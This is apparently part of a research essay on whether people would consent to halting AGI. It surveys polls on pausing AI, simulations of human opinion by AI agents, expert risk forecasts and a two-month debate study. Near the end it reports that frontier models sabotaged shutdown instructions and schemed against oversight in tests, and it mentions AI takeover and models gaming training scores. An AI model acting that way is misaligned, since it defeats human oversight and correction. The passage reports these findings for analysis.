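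Deck and colleagues asked AI agents to choose a principle for distributing income. The agents favoured the same compromise as the human groups, but far more uniformly, so a simulation of humanity built this way could show more agreement than exists. The agents' judgements also changed with the choice of model and the language used to describe each agent's persona. Deck and colleagues cite other work in which models were more loss-averse, and so more like people, when prompted in Spanish or French than in English or Chinese. Loss aversion could easily determine whether a simulated person accepts a risk of extinction.

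### Answers that nobody can check

All these accuracy figures depend on having a real answer to compare with the prediction. Even in medicine, that answer is what a patient says about an imagined illness. It may differ from what she would say once ill, but it still gives researchers something to check the prediction against.

No similar check exists for predictions about a person who has been made fully informed or perfectly rational. If the group predicts that the developer would agree to a halt "if she understood the danger" and she refuses, the group can say that she still doesn't understand, so no answer she gives could count against the prediction. A simulation doesn't help, because a model told to play a wiser version of the developer will produce an answer, but there is no real wiser developer whose answer it can be compared with. High accuracy on her ordinary opinions wouldn't show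 that the model was right about her idealized ones.

A group running such a simulation could also easily get the answer it wanted. Deck and colleagues warn of "translation hacking", or adjusting the design of an AI simulation until it gives the desired result. A survey could expose this if the simulation were predicting people's real opinions, but no survey can check idealized ones. The group could try several models, languages and descriptions of wisdom, then report only the combination that favoured a halt. Publishing every version it tried would at least let others see whether the answer depended on those choices.

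Some idealizations are modest enough to test. Researchers can give people information and time to discuss it, as citizens' assemblies do, and then ask them again. If the group claims only that people would agree to a halt after spending a month with the public evidence, testing a sample of real people could show that the claim is wrong.

### From small stakes to an AGI halt

Most of the experiments used far smaller stakes than those of halting AGI. The largest bonus for harvesting trees was £1.50. Someone who gives up a pound for fairness may not give up her last chance of a cure, and experimenters cannot expose participants to a real risk of extinction to test how they would choose.

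Hiding people's positions has made their views on income, ventilators and harvests less self-serving, so it still seems reasonable to expect the same for AGI, although the percentages are unlikely to carry over. The accuracy of relatives is not a good guide to how well a group could predict strangers' views on a technology that none of them has seen, because the relatives were predicting familiar people's choices about illnesses that doctors could describe.

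Researchers could easily run a closer experiment. They could tell participants that they have a one-in-ten chance of being a dying patient, describe life with and without AGI, and ask whether they would accept a halt if the risk of extinction were 0.1%, 5% or 30%. The answers would give a rough estimate of people's break-even risks, which researchers using the formal models otherwise have to infer from income or life expectancy. Participants might still be bolder about imaginary extinction than about a real risk of it, and the researchers would have to choose the odds.

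## Public opinion, expert forecasts and the effect of discussion

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, but pollsters have asked thousands of people about pausing or banning advanced AI. Their results bear on the simpler version of the claim, that real people, as they are, would have agreed to a halt. It is harder to find out what better-informed people would have said. The closest evidence comes from a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debated it for two months.

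### Polls on pausing and banning

Most polls that come close to asking about a halt are American, and campaigners for stricter rules commissioned some of them. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a British survey that YouGov carried out for one such group. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which covers superintelligence and "expert-level AI", roughly what others call AGI. Respondents in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had to choose between pairs of policies. The news site Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll about Sanders and Casar's bill. The table also includes Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*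 (2026).

| Source | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2,344 UK adults, January 2025 | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans? | 60% for |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations? | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only with proof that it is safe and controllable, or never |
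| | The same people | When should anyone develop expert-level AI? | 40% only with such proof, 17% never |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| | The same people | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 US likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% for, 25% against |
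| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of development? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Support for a pause falls when pollsters offer a milder alternative. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by almost as much. The institute concludes that they were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for a prohibition. In Gaus's terms, most of them prefer the ban to the baseline, but it is not the arrangement they would choose. A group that imposed a halt could therefore cite the 63% as support only if adequate standards were no longer possible, for instance because they would come too late.

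The Quinnipiac results show the same preference for a middle course. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many people evidently think such a danger calls for something less than a halt.

A majority of the Future of Life Institute's respondents would halt expert-level AI, though fewer than would halt superhuman AI, and only 17% wanted nobody ever to build expert-level AI. This fits the earlier finding that people would be more likely to refuse a permanent ban on AGI than any other halt. The permanent ban that 68% supported covers only superintelligence, and respondents had to accept or reject it together with the temporary pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*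 (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

Answers to milder questions about the speed of AI development are stable. In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said "too slowly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports corresponding figures of 64% and 8% from an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

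### What people would give up

When pollsters mention a downside to restricting AI, it is usually losing ground to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But "careful" is an attractive word, and the pollsters seem to have mentioned no downside to that option.

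People were more divided about slowing down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Mentioning China seems to reduce support for a slowdown more than it reduces support for rules.

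All these questions describe an America that restrains itself while China continues. A decisive halt would avoid that disadvantage by stopping Chinese laboratories too, but someone would have to enforce it. The closest pollsters have come to asking about enforcement is asking about cooperation. In a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, a majority of both parties' supporters favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 55% supported coordinating AI standards with allies, compared with 71% for mandatory safety tests before release. People who support treaties might well oppose sabotaging another country's data centres to enforce a halt.

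Pollsters have asked even less about what the patient could lose. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development is an abstract drawback. No pollster appears to have asked whether people would still want a halt if a relative might die because of it.

Differences in attitude by age are another reason for caution about inferring consent from people's interests. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be keener than the young to see AGI soon. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, however, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Only half of the younger group wanted the government to require reviews of the most capable models, compared with 65% of all voters. Concern about AI isn't the same as wanting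 a halt, and older people may expect fewer benefits. But a group that inferred people's answers from their life expectancy would probably have predicted the opposite age difference.

### Whose views are missing

About one person in twenty lives in the United States or Britain. Surveys elsewhere have mostly asked about topics other than halting AGI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, including people in India and Indonesia. Pew asked, among other things, whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). The poll covered Nigeria, Vietnam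 and Brazil but not China.

In Ipsos surveys cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 9 percentage points in China, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. These figures make it risky to assume that the rest of the world shares American worries. Jones's model gives another reason to doubt it, because it predicts that poorer people will accept more risk for the sake of growth. But the survey figures don't show that Chinese or German people would refuse to halt AGI, since someone can think today's AI products do more good than harm and still want a halt.

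None of these samples include children, and surveys that recruit on the web leave out people who are not online. A group that halted AGI today could cite fairly good evidence about what adults in two rich countries think of a pause, but almost no evidence about what humanity as a whole thinks.

### Support for whoever imposes it

Even in those two countries, people can want a halt without wanting a particular actor to impose it. Verasight described its pause as a proposal by "some experts" and didn't say who would enforce it. Data for Progress asked about an act of Congress. We can't infer from either result how people would react if they learned that a company had disabled its competitors' computers overnight.

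Polls on trust suggest that many people would react badly to a halt imposed by AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. In Britain, only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. If Yudkowsky is right that a decisive halt takes a very powerful AI, AI companies would be the actors most able to impose one, and they are among those the public trusts least.

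Governments have some public support for directing AI, but surveys show no clear agreement on who should act. The Future of Life Institute's respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a close second. Balara reports little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party would handle it better.

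Whether people would accept a halt may also depend on why they worry about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. People in the larger group have an obvious reason to fear a few people with a tool that can overpower every laboratory on Earth. They might accept a halt from people they distrust if the alternative were death, but no pollster has asked them.

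### Opinions before and after discussion

A deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after a balanced discussion, would be a better test of what informed people would accept. A citizens' assembly works similarly but ends in recommendations. Both have been held on AI, usually on narrower subjects. In 2023, for example, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta on how chatbots should behave. None appears to have covered an AGI halt.

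The closest evidence on the effect of discussion is a small study of a public lecture. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

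The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

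The audience was self-selected, and its starting estimates show that it was unusual. The event was not neutral either, since the talk was based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the speaker co-wrote the study. The experts' result rests on two people. Still, the difference between the groups matters for hypothetical consent. They arrived with similar estimates and left with different ones because the newcomers moved most. The newcomers also gained the most confidence. A theorist who asks what a newcomer would think "if better informed" could mean after an hour with Soares or after years of study, and she might well reach different conclusions in the two cases.

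Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93% to 96%. They did not ask about a halt.

### How far apart the experts are

The large surveys of expert opinion are now dated. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares cite, found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

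More recent estimates come mostly from individuals, and people who speak publicly about the risk aren't a random sample of experts. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scores.

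In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand shocks.

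A new benchmark record would do little to settle this dispute, since both sides expect more of them. If Christiano is right, there may be no time for the reforms that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want. If three years passed without what he warns of, that would count against his warning, though not decisively, because he describes a high risk rather than a certainty.

A single probability may also be the wrong way to express what experts know. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. They compare it to a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and you have no reason to favour any particular value in that range. If a person's knowledge of AI supports only a range like this, and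 her break-even risk falls inside it, there may be no fact about whether she would accept a halt on the evidence she has.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* was a follow-up study designed to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field.

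The sceptics and the worried participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance to look for evidence that would change their minds.

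They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After the discussion, the most pessimistic sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the most optimistic worried participant. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to GPT-4, released that spring, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

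The disagreement also remained under a looser definition of catastrophe. For an event in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median probabilities were 1% and 32%.

These figures are close to the developer's 0.1% and the young person's 30%, so real people do disagree this much. The project is also evidence against the claim that the developer would have agreed "if she had understood the danger". Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, and therefore doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the gap. Aumann's theorem suggests that participants should have converged if they had shared a prior and completely trusted one another's reasoning.

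### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's estimates. For illustration, suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average is what she believes already:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%.$$

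This must be true, because a person who expected the evidence to lower her estimate should lower it now. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer would change her estimate a lot, in either direction. It narrows a disagreement only if the answers tend to bring the two sides' estimates closer together.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. If years passed without one, the worried group would be reassured. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This figure is an average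 over both possible answers, so an alarming discovery could have a larger effect.

Some of that evidence now exists. The AI Policy Institute notes that frontier models have sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against oversight in controlled tests. These findings address only part of the crux, because an AI that resists shutdown in a test may still be unable to survive on its own outside the test.

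The worried participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in whether AI would seek power harmfully. Evidence that answered one side's main question would often not change the other side's mind. Neither side cared much about AI's near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate.

### Facts, assumptions or values

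Much of the disagreement disappears over long enough periods. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The groups differed mainly on timing, with the worried group expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) draws attention to this partial agreement, which is easy to miss when comparing 0.12% with 20%.

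In principle, time will show whether 2045 or 2450 is more accurate, but that is little help to anyone who must decide about a halt now. The dates also depend on background assumptions that evidence can test only slowly. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes gradually, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

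The assumption of gradual change has since proved inaccurate where people can check it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

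This should make sceptics less confident that there is plenty of time. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups in the tournament had often agreed about short-term progress while disagreeing about where it would lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update on timelines gives sceptics another reason to doubt that there is plenty of time. Forecasters estimated when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050, so on this question at least, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

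The estimates date from 2023, and the journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), covers the same collaboration, so the participants might answer differently today. There were also few participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their stubbornness doesn't show that most people would be equally hard to persuade. Both groups would have shifted their views a good deal on learning that their own peers had changed their minds, which suggests that loyalties play a part. The researchers think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

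Values are harder to assess, because the project asked for forecasts and not whether anyone would accept a halt. Participants' remarks suggest that their probabilities are a poor guide to whether they would. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance. One version of the break-even formula sets the value of life under a halt at 1 and lets extinction be worse than nothing. In that version, a person who thinks AGI would make life twice as good but refuses a 1% risk must value extinction at −98 or lower. The median worried participant, whose forecast was 20%, would be indifferent between AGI and a lasting halt if she valued extinction at 0 and thought AGI would make life a quarter better.

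A sceptic and a worried person might therefore want the same halt, even though two months of argument could not close the gap between their forecasts, and two worried people might want different things. Because forecasts don't show whether people agree about a halt, a researcher would have to ask each of them about a particular one, specifying how long it would last, what would be given up and who would impose it.

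*An ‘AGI Emergency Eject Criteria’ consensus could be really useful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes asking AI researchers which properties a system would have to demonstrate before they agreed to stop all development, and looking for an answer that at least 70% of them share. Sceptics who want demonstrations could name such a property without first accepting anyone's estimate of the risk. One reply warns that everyone would continue development until a system met the criteria, and another predicts that some researchers would not name any property. A researcher who did name one would have actually consented to a halt under that condition, but could still object to a company enforcing it by itself.
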